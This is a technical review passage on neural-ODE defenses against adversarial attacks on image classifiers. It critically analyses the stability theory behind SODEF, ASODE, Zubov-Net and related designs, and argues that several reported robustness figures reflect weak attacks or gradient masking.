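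Their experiments also show why the exponent must be interpreted together with the final linear layer, which it leaves out. The ridge and the decision boundary did not coincide completely, and Kuehn and Wöhrer attribute the difference to that layer. When they penalised large exponents over the whole time interval from 0 to 10, the exponents in one network fell almost equally everywhere, but the classification regions hardly changed because the final layer compensated for the shorter trajectories. Low exponents by themselves may therefore reflect only a change of scale. Penalising the exponents only from time 0 to 2 widened the band of low-confidence predictions around the boundary, which they interpret as better robustness.

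### Perturbing SODEF's features and images

Kang and colleagues tested the flow separately from the extractor by applying FGSM to the features z(0). At an attack strength of 0.5, accuracy was zero without an ODE, 18.5% with a plain neural ODE and 59.9% with SODEF. This is the most direct evidence in their paper that SODEF tolerates larger feature perturbations than the other two networks.

Accuracy under FGSM is an upper estimate of accuracy under the worst perturbation of the same size, because FGSM takes only one gradient step. The test also measures the region that the read-out assigns to the right class at time T, which may not match the basin. Kang and colleagues define FGSM so that a strength of 0.5 changes each feature by 0.5, which gives the full perturbation an l2 length of 4 for 64 features and 12.6 for 640.

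The SODEF paper does not report the scale of the features in each network, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. SODEF fixes its read-out vectors at length 1, so it can make confident predictions only if the final state is long. With ten classes and the optimal vectors, a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 requires a final state of length about 6. A network with a trained read-out can reach the same loss with shorter features and larger read-out weights. If the comparison networks had trained read-outs, a perturbation of 0.5 may have been larger relative to their features than to SODEF's. Dividing the perturbation by the typical distance between the features of different classes would remove this ambiguity.

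A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that even an unlimited basin is not enough. Kang and colleagues used the linear flow

dz/dt = -CCᵀz

on ten features, where C is a trained 10-by-10 matrix. If C is invertible, every state converges to 0, so the basin is the entire feature space. On CIFAR-10, PGD with a budget of 0.1 nevertheless reduced accuracy from 91.5% to 29.2%. A network with the same fixed read-out but no ODE kept 20.5%, so the flow with the largest possible basin gained about 9 percentage points. As with dz/dt = -z, all ten classes share a single basin, so an attack can change the prediction without leaving it.

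Attacks on images give upper limits on the safe radius in input space. For the full SODEF on CIFAR-10, PGD with a budget of 0.1 reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 55.6%, so for about 39% of the test images, a perturbation within that budget causes misclassification. On CIFAR-100, the share is about 66%.

It isn't entirely clear how large this budget is. In the appendix on attack strength, Kang and colleagues note that they normalise CIFAR pixel values, which includes dividing them by about 0.2. If the budget of 0.1 applies to the original pixel scale from 0 to 1, as a literal reading suggests, it is more than three times the common budget of 8/255. If it applies after normalisation, it is only about 0.02 on the original scale, or 5/255, and the upper limit on the safe radius for the images that the attack fools is also five times smaller.

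For the images that survive these attacks, the results give no lower limit on the safe radius.

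## How do later designs shape the basins?

SODEF's penalties apply at the features of individual training images, and the rest of the training determines the shape of the basins. Later designs are meant to control the basins more directly. ASODE moves them into input space, where attacks occur. Other designs place one equilibrium per class, build a flow whose basin boundary is known exactly, or train the basins to match the decision regions.

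### A flow on the image itself

In ASODE, Li and colleagues put the neural ODE in front of the network instead of behind it. The state starts at the image itself, z(0) = x, and follows

dz/dt = f(z, t)

up to T = 5. The result is a restored image, which an ordinary network then classifies. Every clean image should be an asymptotically stable equilibrium, so that an attacked copy flows back to it. If this worked, the basin would lie in input space, and its radius would be an attack budget without any conversion through an extractor's Lipschitz constant.

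Because f depends on time, x is an equilibrium only if f(x, t) = 0 at every t. Stability is also harder to test. Freezing f at one moment gives an ordinary flow with its own Jacobian, but the time-dependent flow can be unstable even when every frozen flow is stable. In the earlier two-feature example, a perturbation grew for a while before it decayed. If the equation keeps changing in a way that restarts this early growth, the perturbation never decays.

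Theorem 3 of Li and colleagues rules this out by requiring f to change slowly. Suppose that in every frozen flow the distance to x is at most C · e^(-κt) times its initial value, that the norm of the Jacobian is at most η, and that the time derivative of f is at most s times the distance to x. Then x is exponentially stable if, for some p above 1 + η/κ,

s < κ · [(p - 1)κ - η] / (p · C^p).

With κ = η = 1 and no early growth (C = 1), any s below 1 is slow enough. If perturbations can double before they decay (C = 2), s has to stay below about 0.04.

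The theorem requires this decay from every starting state, so every trajectory would have to converge to x, which can be true for at most one clean image. A local version would avoid this problem but, like SODEF's theory, would not determine the size of the basin.

Another, deeper conflict is that Li and colleagues assume each clean image sits in a small ball of other clean images with the same label, yet want all of these images to be asymptotically stable equilibria. The argument behind Kang and colleagues' Lemma 3 rules this out in input space too. Making f depend on time does not help, because f would still be zero throughout the ball at all times.

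### How can the flow know the clean image?

The linearised equation behind ASODE, dz/dt = A(t) · (z - x), contains the clean image x, but the trained network receives only the current state and the time. For a new image, it therefore has to infer the direction back to x from the attacked pixels.

A flow placed in front of the extractor can partly undo an attack. In the earlier two-pixel example, all natural images had x₂ = 0, and an attacker moved the class A image (0.7, 0) into class B by changing x₂ by -0.15. The flow dx₁/dt = 0, dx₂/dt = -x₂ leaves every natural image where it is and shrinks the attacker's change to -0.001 by T = 5. The feature x₁ + 10x₂ is then 0.69 instead of -0.8, so the attack fails.

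A change to x₁, however, survives in full, because it produces another natural image and the flow acts identically on an altered image and a clean one with the same pixels. The Jacobian of this flow has eigenvalues 0 and -1, so the flow fails ASODE's stability conditions even though it does what a good denoiser should. Requiring every clean image to be asymptotically stable is therefore the wrong way to express the reasonable goal of removing unnatural changes.

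The training loss is closer to the reasonable goal than the theory is. It rewards the flow for returning each training image unchanged and for restoring it from several sampled neighbours. Further terms penalise motion at the clean image, change of f over time, and Jacobians that fail conditions like SODEF's. However, the printed penalty on the diagonal, exp(-Σ|J_ii|), ignores the sign of the entries, as does SODEF's dominance penalty. Both Jacobian penalties are therefore practically zero even when the Jacobian has +1 along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which makes the flow enlarge every perturbation. As printed, only the term for restoring images from sampled neighbours trains the flow to shrink perturbations. After 50 epochs, Li and colleagues freeze the flow and train the classifier behind it for another 100.

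They attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD, using l-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ODE | 99.45 | 9.87 | 0.36 | 95.20 | 47.54 | 3.18 |
| TisODE | 99.41 | 36.82 | 1.78 | 95.12 | 43.37 | 3.82 |
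| SODEF | 99.44 | 63.36 | 45.25 | 95.00 | 68.05 | 55.59 |
| ASODE | 99.44 | 65.13 | 46.85 | 95.16 | 69.94 | 57.35 |

ASODE beats SODEF by 1.6 to 1.9 points under every attack, which is the basis for the claim that it outperforms the state of the art. The lead is small, and the paper does not report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so I would treat it as only weak evidence that ASODE is more robust.

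The SODEF row is also puzzling. Its clean and PGD figures for CIFAR-10 match those Kang and colleagues reported for a nominal budget of 0.1, even though Li and colleagues state that they re-implemented the baselines. Different pixel scales could explain part of the difference in budget, but probably not such exact agreement.

ASODE loses only 0.04 points of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images compared with the network without an ODE, so its flow must leave most of them nearly intact. If the flow moved each new image onto a training image, that training image would often be from the wrong class, and accuracy would drop more.

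### One equilibrium for each class

Luo and colleagues object that both SODEF and ASODE tie an equilibrium to each clean sample and overlook the broader basin of the class. An attacked cat image, for example, only has to reach the region of cats, not return to its own clean copy.

In *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026) fix one equilibrium per class before training. The state z(t) evolves until time T, and the classifier returns the class whose equilibrium is nearest to z(T), so it needs no separate read-out. The training loss is the squared distance between z(T) and the equilibrium of the correct class.

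The flow has the form

dz/dt = -z + A₁ · σ(A₂z + b₂) + b₁,

where σ is the activation function of the hidden units. For a chosen state z_l to be an equilibrium, A₁ has to map the hidden activations at z_l to z_l - b₁. With A₂ and the two offsets given, this is a linear equation for A₁, and ten classes give ten such equations. One part of A₁ solves them exactly. The other part acts only on hidden directions perpendicular to all ten activation vectors, so training can change it freely without moving any equilibrium. With 1,000 hidden units, 990 directions remain free. Pacifico and colleagues cite their own earlier proof that this costs no expressive power: the network can still approximate any continuous flow that is zero at the chosen points.

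Planting makes the chosen states equilibria but does not make them stable. In a test on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), Pacifico and colleagues chose initial weights that gave all 7,840 eigenvalues at the ten equilibria positive real parts. After 80 epochs, all the real parts were negative and the largest was -0.32, although the loss contained no term for the Jacobian. They attribute this to unstable equilibria pushing away the trajectories that approach them, which keeps the distance at time T large. On CIFAR-10, where the flow works on 320 features from a convolutional extractor, every planted equilibrium was stable in all five runs.

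SODEF's Jacobian penalties may be unnecessary once the loss rewards arrival at a fixed point. However, the loss only weakly favors stable equilibria when perturbations grow slowly compared with 1/T, where T is the integration time. When Pacifico and colleagues moved the equilibria very far from the data, some equilibria stayed unstable after training. Images near the unstable ones were classified correctly at time T but misclassified later.

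Small perturbations around the stable equilibria on CIFAR-10 do not shrink especially fast either. The slowest eigenvalue at each equilibrium lies between -0.99 and -0.55, so a perturbation along the slowest direction shrinks to between 9% and 27% of its original size over T = 2.4. Under dz/dt = -z with T = 5, it would shrink to 0.7%.

The design also reverses SODEF's restriction on speed. The equilibria on CIFAR-10 lie at distance 17 from the origin, so a state that starts at the origin has to average a speed of about 7 to reach one by T. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the planted flow reached 84.4% accuracy and an ordinary network with the same number of parameters reached 84.7%, a difference within the run-to-run variation. The flow took 21% more operations per image. Pacifico and colleagues claim that the design is interpretable, not that it is more accurate, and they test no adversarial attack.

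### A class enclosed by another

A flow with planted equilibria may also have unplanted ones. For example, the one-feature flow dz/dt = -z + 1.313 · tanh(z) has planted equilibria at -1 and +1 and an unplanted one at 0. The equilibrium at 0 is unstable and does little harm, but an unplanted stable equilibrium has its own basin.

Pacifico and colleagues train a classifier on a disk of class 1 surrounded by a ring of class 2, both in the plane. They plant the two equilibria outside the ring, at (1.5, 0) and (-1.5, 0). The disk did not reach its equilibrium in any of six training runs. In the run they describe in detail, it spiralled into an unplanted stable equilibrium at about (0.43, 0.02), inside the original disk. No test point of the disk ended within 0.3 of its planted equilibrium.

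This happens because trajectories cannot cross. If every point on a circle within the ring and around the disk converges to the equilibrium of class 2, the whole circle eventually lies in a tiny neighbourhood of that equilibrium. The disk is still inside the circle, so it converges to the wrong equilibrium too. A flow in the plane could at best let the disk escape through a narrow corridor in the ring, misclassifying the ring points in the corridor, but training found the internal attractor instead.

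The problem is hard to see from the accuracy. The planar model still classified 93.4% of test points correctly, because the unplanted equilibrium happens to lie closer to class 1's target than to class 2's. When Pacifico and colleagues moved class 1's target to (3.5, 0), which puts the entire data set nearer to class 2's target, average accuracy fell to 77.6%. The same model reached 99.98% on two classes that lie side by side, so the optimiser was not the cause.

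Pacifico and colleagues fix this case by appending a third coordinate, set to zero for every data point, and leaving the rest of the set-up unchanged. The disk now dips below the plane, passes under the ring and rises to its target. Accuracy reaches 99.5%, and 94% of the disk points end within 0.3 of their equilibrium. The extra dimension works because a ring does not enclose anything in three dimensions, but a ball inside a complete spherical shell would still be trapped and would need a fourth dimension.

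As a defense, the extra dimension only helps clean points reach the right place. The disk and the ring share a border, so a tiny push across it changes the class however many dimensions the flow has. The extra dimension also doesn't rule out other unplanted attractors. With hundreds of features, finding them requires searching the whole space for equilibria, and the eigenvalues at the planted points give no information about them.

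### An exactly known basin

Planting fixes where an equilibrium is and leaves the edge of its basin to training. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* fixes the edge as well, for a single equilibrium at 0. It learns an arbitrary flow f₀ together with a Lyapunov function V, and then corrects f₀. Let u be the unit vector in the direction in which V rises fastest. The corrected flow is

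f = f₀ - (u · f₀) · u - ω · (1 - V²) · u,

where ω is a learned function that is positive everywhere except at 0. The second term removes all the uphill or downhill motion of f₀, and the third replaces it with a prescribed amount. Along the corrected flow,

dV/dt = -|∇V| · ω · (1 - V²),

which is a variant of Zubov's equation. V falls wherever it is below 1, stays constant where it equals 1, and rises where it is above 1. No trajectory crosses the level V = 1, and Proposition 2 of the paper concludes that the basin is exactly the set where V is below 1. With one feature, V = z² and ω = |z| give dz/dt = -z · (1 - z⁴). States between -1 and 1 converge to 0, and states outside move away.

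The result holds for all weights that meet the smoothness conditions, provided that ∇V is zero only at 0. It needs no penalty or subsequent verification. Motion along the level sets of V remains free, so trajectories can still curve and spiral. The paper proves that such flows can approximate any sufficiently smooth flow with an exponentially stable equilibrium, on any closed and bounded part of the basin that contains a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

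The model was built for another task, imitating an unknown dynamical system from recorded trajectories, and its experiments use two-dimensional systems. In this task, the learned basin can differ from that of the real system, which caused the misplaced states mentioned earlier. A classifier would not have this problem, because its learned flow does not have to match another system.

A classifier needs several stable equilibria, but this construction allows only one. If the Lyapunov function V had a local minimum for each class and rose in all directions far away, there would be a saddle point between two minima where ∇V is zero, leaving the correction without a direction u. A single flow of this kind can therefore only separate points inside the basin from points outside it.

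Even that decision doesn't require solving the differential equation, because a state belongs to the basin if V(z(0)) is below 1, and checking this takes one evaluation of V. An attacker who wants to leave the basin has to change the image so that V(z(0)) rises to 1. Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends on the extractor and V, not on the flow. A successor for images would also have to bound how fast V(h(x)) can change with the pixels.

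### Lyapunov functions as the classifier

Zubov-Net, the design of Luo and colleagues, gives every class its own Lyapunov function and uses these functions as the read-out. A ResNet-18 extracts the features, a neural ODE runs on them to T = 1, and for each class i a network computes a convex function V_i that is zero at the equilibrium c_i and positive elsewhere. With

W_i = 1 - e^(-V_i),

values near 0 mean "close to class i" and values near 1 mean "far from it". The probability of class i is proportional to 1/W_i - α, where α is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose that W is 0.1 for the correct class and 0.9 for the nine others. With α = 0 the correct class gets a probability of 50%, and as α approaches 1 this rises to 90%.

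The training loss has three main parts:

- The classification loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability.
- The consistency loss is the squared error in Zubov's equation, dW_i/dt = -Φ · (1 - W_i), where Φ is the squared distance to the nearest equilibrium.
- The separation loss takes points on the edge of one class's region and pushes up the W of all other classes there.

An ordinary linear layer supplies an additional cross-entropy loss during training. Its rows are also the equilibria and, as in SODEF, point in directions as different as possible. To find states that violate Zubov's equation, Luo and colleagues start from each image's recorded trajectory and take five gradient steps to increase the consistency loss. This takes less computation than LyaNet's uniform sampling.

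Their theorems assume a consistency loss of exactly zero. In that case, the region where W_i is below 1 equals the basin of c_i, and the regions of different classes do not overlap. A trajectory that ends in the correct region has been there from the start. Any attack shorter than

(1 - W_y(z(0))) / (L_h · L_W)

leaves the final state in the region of the correct class y, where L_h and L_W are the Lipschitz constants of the extractor and of W_y.

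The assumption cannot hold for two or more classes. V_i is the output of a network plus a multiple of the squared distance to c_i, so it is finite everywhere and W_i is below 1 at every state. Each class's region is therefore the entire feature space, and a zero loss would require every state to converge to every equilibrium at once. In the exact theory, V becomes infinite at the edge of the basin, so W reaches 1 there, but a network of this kind cannot produce an infinite V.

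A likely repair is to choose a level ρ < 1, define the region as the set where W_i < ρ, and replace the factor 1 - W_i with ρ - W_i. The regions could then be bounded and separate. Zubov-Net's boundary-sampling algorithm already searches for a level called ρ, but the theorems do not use it.

In training, the consistency loss levelled off near 0.03. Luo and colleagues consider this close enough to zero to explain the gains in their experiments, and they leave the theory of a small but nonzero loss to future work. The sampled loss covers only the correct class's equation near the trajectories of that class's images, so it can become small even though the full condition is impossible to satisfy.

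They also defend the use of convex functions, whose sublevel sets are always convex. They consider N random points of one class and M of another, drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional cube, and give a lower bound on the probability that no point of the second class falls inside the convex hull of the first. The probability is 1 if d is at least N + 1. For 5,000 points per class and 512 features, however, their bound is below 10^(-3,000). The bound is probably far too pessimistic, but it does not support using convex functions at that size. Real features are also not uniformly distributed.

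### What Zubov-Net gains, and from which part

Luo and colleagues compare Zubov-Net with SODEF, LyaNet and two other stable flows, Proj-NODE and FxTS-Net, all with a ResNet-18 feature extractor. Proj-NODE corrects the flow so that every point in the space converges to one equilibrium. FxTS-Net, which the same group designed earlier, trains the flow to converge within a preset time. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacks have an l-infinity budget of 16/255, and PGD takes ten steps.

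| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Jitter | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.11 | 30.99 | 51.97 | 6.90 | not reported |
| Plain neural ODE | 91.45 | 32.37 | 52.23 | 7.02 | not reported |
| Proj-NODE | 90.03 | 38.12 | 56.77 | 16.81 | 3.31 |
| SODEF | 90.19 | 40.88 | 57.15 | 20.02 | not reported |
| LyaNet | 88.34 | 48.08 | 55.16 | 20.55 | 4.32 |
| FxTS-Net | 88.52 | 48.18 | 55.86 | 22.14 | not reported |
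| Zubov-Net | 91.29 | 53.77 | 59.37 | 37.78 | 6.84 |

Zubov-Net averaged 57.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across five white-box attacks at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, compared with 51.0% for FxTS-Net, 50.2% for LyaNet and 47.1% for SODEF. Its lead over the next best design shrinks to 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.05 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Luo and colleagues suggest that basins are harder to keep apart when there are many of them.

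The PGD results do not appear to come from a working attack. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 52% accuracy at a perturbation size of 16/255, whereas the undefended network in the ASODE experiments kept 3% at half that size. PGD also did less damage than the single-step FGSM, and doubling the perturbation size from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the ResNet's accuracy by only half a percentage point. An average that includes these figures is a poor measure of worst-case robustness.

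The ablation tests, which remove one part at a time, cover five kinds of image corruption and five attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The plain neural ODE averages 58.2% accuracy across these ten tests. The Lyapunov read-out with only the classification losses raises the average to 64.5%, and adding the consistency and separation losses raises it to 67.1%. The read-out thus accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement, without any term that aligns the basins with the classes. Its share is larger under Jitter, where accuracy rises from 18.3% to 42.9% with the read-out and to 44.9% when the two losses are added. Changing the read-out also changes the gradients that the attacker follows, so gradient masking could explain some of the gain.

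One ablation supports the criticism of rigid stability conditions. Luo and colleagues replaced Zubov's equation with an inequality that allows W to fall faster than prescribed. W then fell about twice as fast on average along the trajectories. This faster decay towards the equilibrium lowered clean accuracy from 90.7% to 89.8% and average accuracy over the ten tests from 65.7% to 64.3%.

Zubov-Net's accuracy was 57.8% under a ten-step version of APGD, the adaptive form of PGD that AutoAttack includes, but only 6.8% under AutoAttack itself at the same budget. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, helped much more. The best of three adversarially trained networks had 25.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Zubov-Net trained with one of these methods, TRADES, had 25.8%.

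## Does the reported robustness survive stronger attacks?

Zubov-Net's drop under AutoAttack showed that a robust accuracy figure means little unless we know which attack was used to measure it. The best-known figures for SODEF and LyaNet date from 2021 and 2022. Researchers have since rechecked some of them using attacks designed to get around the ODE.

### The figures from 2021 and 2022

SODEF's most striking result is on CIFAR-100. When Kang and colleagues ran AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.5, SODEF kept 79.10% accuracy, while a plain neural ODE kept 1.33%. SODEF's accuracy on clean images is about 88%, so the attack appeared to lower this by only about nine points, even though SODEF was trained without adversarial examples.

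They also attached SODEF to the TRADES network, already trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, SODEF raised accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%. With an l2 budget of 0.5, it raised accuracy from 59.42% to 67.75%. These gains are much smaller, but they are easier to check because the TRADES network is robust on its own and anyone can download it.

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested LyaNet only with PGD, using ten steps of size 2/255. The table gives their test errors in percent. The attack budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity and 127/255 in l2. "Continuous-in-depth" is the high-dimensional network they trained with the path-integral algorithm.

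| Data and norm | Neural ODE | Monte Carlo LyaNet | Continuous-in-depth | Path-integral LyaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, l-infinity | 77.90 | 46.33 | 91.85 | 93.96 |
| FashionMNIST, l2 | 29.85 | 25.14 | 45.87 | 46.54 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 75.70 | 58.97 | 88.79 | 91.03 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 38.91 | 38.25 | 41.53 | 39.82 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 92.77 | 91.08 | 97.12 | 97.77 |
| CIFAR-100, l2 | 81.70 | 81.91 | 80.34 | 78.68 |

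Monte Carlo training helps a lot in the l-infinity norm on the two data sets with ten classes, but hardly at all on CIFAR-100. The path-integral version is slightly worse than its baseline in l-infinity on all three data sets. On CIFAR-100, LyaNet's l-infinity error and its clean error (41.07%) both match those of the ResNet-18 baseline to two decimal places, which may be a copying mistake and should be checked.

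The attack was also weak. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 23.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the undefended network in the ASODE experiments kept 3.2% under PGD at about the same budget. The l2 results are even harder to interpret because, if the step size of 2/255 applied there too, ten steps could cover at most 20/255, less than a sixth of the budget. Luo and colleagues later trained their own LyaNet and measured 4.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, although at twice the l-infinity budget.

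### How SONet's robustness disappeared

A network called SONet shows how far a PGD result can mislead. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, built it from blocks with two coupled states, x and z, that follow

dx/dt = σ(-Wᵀz - γx) and dz/dt = σ(Wx - γz).

Here σ is an increasing activation function and γ is a small damping constant. Without σ and γ, the flow is a pure rotation, so the distance between a clean state and a perturbed one never changes. This is Lyapunov stability in the strict sense, which does not require perturbations to shrink. In the experiments γ was 0, so even the idealised theory gave no reason to expect them to shrink.

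The proof for the full block also has a gap. It uses the eigenvalues of the Jacobian to bound the length of the combined state (x, z) by its initial value. But with W = 1, x = z = 1 and an activation that multiplies negative inputs by 0.01, z grows at a speed of about 1 while x shrinks at about 0.01, so the length increases at first.

SONet nevertheless did very well against PGD without adversarial training, and so did SOBlock, a ten-layer ResNet in which only the first layer is such a block. The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of the larger versions of both with that of a ResNet trained on attacked images using TRADES. All attacks have an l-infinity budget of 0.031.

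| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

The last two attacks are CW and SPSA. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses gradients of the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, rather than the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. SPSA estimates how to change the image by comparing the scores of randomly altered copies, so it needs no gradients from the network.

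SPSA doesn't use the network's gradients, so it has less information than PGD and should do less damage. On the TRADES network it does, with 66% accuracy under SPSA and 45% under PGD. On SOBlock the order reverses, with 12% under SPSA and 62% under PGD. PGD missed adversarial images that SPSA found, so the 62% is a result of gradient masking.

### Was the solver to blame?

Huang and colleagues attribute the masking to solvers that adapt their step size. Such a solver computes two estimates of the next state, takes their difference as the error, and shortens the step if the error exceeds a tolerance. The steps therefore depend on the image. At a tolerance of 0.1, the solver's one intermediate time point was 0.262 after the first PGD iteration and 0.244 after the thousandth. Huang and colleagues argue that such shifts disturb the gradients.

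To test this, they trained networks with different solvers, now using a much larger ResNet as the base. All the networks below had clean accuracy between 87% and 95%. Dopri5 is an adaptive solver, and the fixed-step solvers took steps of length 1.

| Solver | SOBlock, PGD 20 | SOBlock, PGD 1,000 | Plain ODE, PGD 20 | Plain ODE, PGD 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
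| Runge–Kutta 4, fixed steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20 | 63.20 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.01 | 64.66 | 46.40 | 37.20 | 8.36 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87 | 46.20 | 36.19 | 7.75 |

The large difference between fixed and adaptive steps also appears in the plain neural ODE. This casts doubt on older comparisons, including those of Yan and colleagues, in which neural ODEs looked more robust than convolutional networks under PGD.

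The masking is better established than the explanation for it. As the tolerance goes to zero, an adaptive solver approaches the exact flow, so errors from its step sizes should vanish, and so should the apparent robustness if those errors cause it. But lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 changed SOBlock's accuracy by less than a percentage point, and with Bosh3, another adaptive solver, accuracy had no consistent trend as the tolerance changed.

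More importantly, CW computes its gradients through the same kind of solver as PGD, and it reduced the smaller SOBlock networks to 0% accuracy. Those gradients must have contained enough information for an attack. CW and SPSA both use the gap between class scores instead of cross-entropy loss, whose gradients are tiny when a network is very confident, so the choice of loss is probably part of the reason PGD was less effective.

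Each row of the table also comes from a different trained network, and the choice of solver may affect both what the network learns and how well an attacker can compute gradients through it. A cleaner test would take one network trained with Dopri5, compute the attack with a fixed-step solver, and then run the altered images through the network with Dopri5.

### A stable flow flattens the gradient too

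Even with a perfect solver, an attacker's gradient has to pass backwards through the flow. If the flow shrinks a small perturbation by a factor of 1,000 on the way to the read-out, it shrinks the gradient with respect to the starting state by about the same factor. Contraction therefore removes the gradient signal that PGD uses, whether or not the edge of the basin is further away.

An example with two features shows how this can affect an attack. The first feature follows dz₁/dt = z₁ - z₁³, the toy flow from before, and the second follows dz₂/dt = -z₂/2. The read-out adds the final z₁ and one hundredth of the final z₂, and returns class A if the sum is positive. A clean image of class A has the features (0.7, 0), and the attacker may move them a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Moving z₁ to -0.1 succeeds at every T.

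Suppose the attacker instead starts at the clean features and follows the gradient in small steps. The table shows how strongly the read-out's sum depends on each feature at the start, and the result of the attack.

| T | Slope in z₁ | Slope in z₂ | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.0061 | succeeds |
| 5 | 0.00013 | 0.00082 | succeeds |
| 6 | 0.000018 | 0.00050 | gets stuck with z₁ at about 0.67 |
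| 10 | 0.000000006 | 0.000067 | gets stuck with z₁ at about 0.70 |

At T = 6 the attacker uses almost the whole budget on z₂, which cannot change the class, because the flow has flattened the dependence on z₁ much more than the dependence on z₂. Measured robustness therefore jumps between T = 5 and T = 6, even though the distance to the boundary, and so the true robustness, is practically the same in every row.

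Attacks that only compare scores have the same difficulty. At T = 10, starting values of 0.5 and 0.7 for z₁ both end so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1 in single precision. Changing z₁ therefore has no visible effect on the scores until the attack happens to cross the boundary.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found a real case of this kind in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. One defense they examined alters each image to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts. Apart from rare numerical effects, this cannot change any prediction, so it cannot make the network more robust. The defense's developers had reported 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted class, reduced this to 66.6%, the same accuracy as the undefended network under that attack.

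So we would see small gradients and failed attacks with a truly stable classifier, but also with a fragile one behind a contracting flow. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues treat vanishing gradients as a form of robustness, but this example shows that vanishing gradients don't imply robustness. To tell the two cases apart, an attacker has to find the perturbation without using the flow's gradient, for instance on a copy of the network without the ODE.

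LyaNet should suffer less from this effect because the image enters its differential equation at every moment, so contraction does not remove the image's influence. The doubts about LyaNet's figures come mainly from the ten-step attack.

### Warning signs in SODEF's own results

SODEF's CIFAR-100 accuracy under AutoAttack depends on the integration time in a way that resembles the two-feature example. Kang and colleagues measured 4.33% at T = 6 and 78.80% at T = 8. Real contraction at a rate of 1 would shrink a perturbation to 14% of its size between those times, but it would do the same between T = 4 and T = 6, so we would expect accuracy to climb more gradually. A jump this sudden is what we would see if the attack began to miss adversarial examples that still exist. It doesn't prove masking, though, because many attacked states might happen to cross the decision boundary at about the same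 time. The headline result would presumably disappear at T = 5, the value Kang and colleagues used in many of their other experiments.

The individual attacks in AutoAttack provide more evidence. On CIFAR-10 with T = 10, the black-box Square Attack did more damage to SODEF than the white-box APGD attacks, the same reversal that exposed SONet. The code repository of Kang and colleagues lists the results for SODEF on top of TRADES, again in percent:

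| Attack | TRADES, l-infinity | With SODEF, l-infinity | TRADES, l2 | With SODEF, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.18 | 85.48 | 85.18 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08 | 70.90 | 61.74 | 74.35 |
| APGD, score differences | 53.70 | 64.15 | 59.22 | 68.55 |
| Square | 59.12 | 62.21 | 72.65 | 76.02 |
| FAB | 54.18 | 82.92 | 60.31 | 83.15 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 53.69 | 57.76 | 59.42 | 67.75 |

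Square is the weakest of the four attacks on TRADES and, in the l-infinity norm, the strongest on SODEF. FAB, which relies on gradients, almost stops working on SODEF, where it lowers accuracy by about two points, compared with 31 on TRADES. Adding SODEF raises accuracy under Square by only three points, but raises it by 10 to 29 points under the three gradient-based attacks.

In the row for all four attacks, AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds. On TRADES in l-infinity, the best single attack comes within 0.01 points of the combined result, so the others add almost nothing. On SODEF, the combined result is 4.5 points below the best single attack, so even the best one misses many images that another can break. All four may well miss further images.

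(The l2 column for TRADES contains a small inconsistency, since the combined accuracy of 59.42% should not exceed the 59.22% of one of its parts. It does not affect the comparison.)

Transferred attacks gave Kang and colleagues conflicting results. In one test on CIFAR-10, PGD applied directly to SODEF left 55.59% accuracy, while images transferred from a substitute network left about 34%. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one working on a substitute. The direct attack therefore missed perturbations that would have worked, and 55.59%, the figure in the comparison with ASODE, overstates SODEF's robustness by more than 20 points. In another test the transferred attack was weaker than the direct one, as it should be without gradient masking. But that test used the variant with a linear flow, which shrinks a given perturbation by the same factor wherever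 it starts. The gradient therefore remains a good guide over long distances, and the result is weak evidence about the full, nonlinear SODEF.

Kang and colleagues also compared solvers and found that SODEF's accuracy under FGSM was similar with fixed and adaptive steps. This is some evidence against the explanation that Huang and colleagues gave for SONet, but it does not rule out gradient masking. FGSM takes a single step, whereas the large differences between solvers for SONet appeared under PGD. A contracting flow also flattens the gradient with any accurate solver.

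### An independent test on TRADES

Croce and colleagues included SODEF among nine defenses that do extra computation for each test image. They chose the version built on TRADES because its trained weights were public, and they used the original code with T = 5. They computed the perturbations on the plain TRADES network, without using the flow, and then fed the altered images to SODEF.

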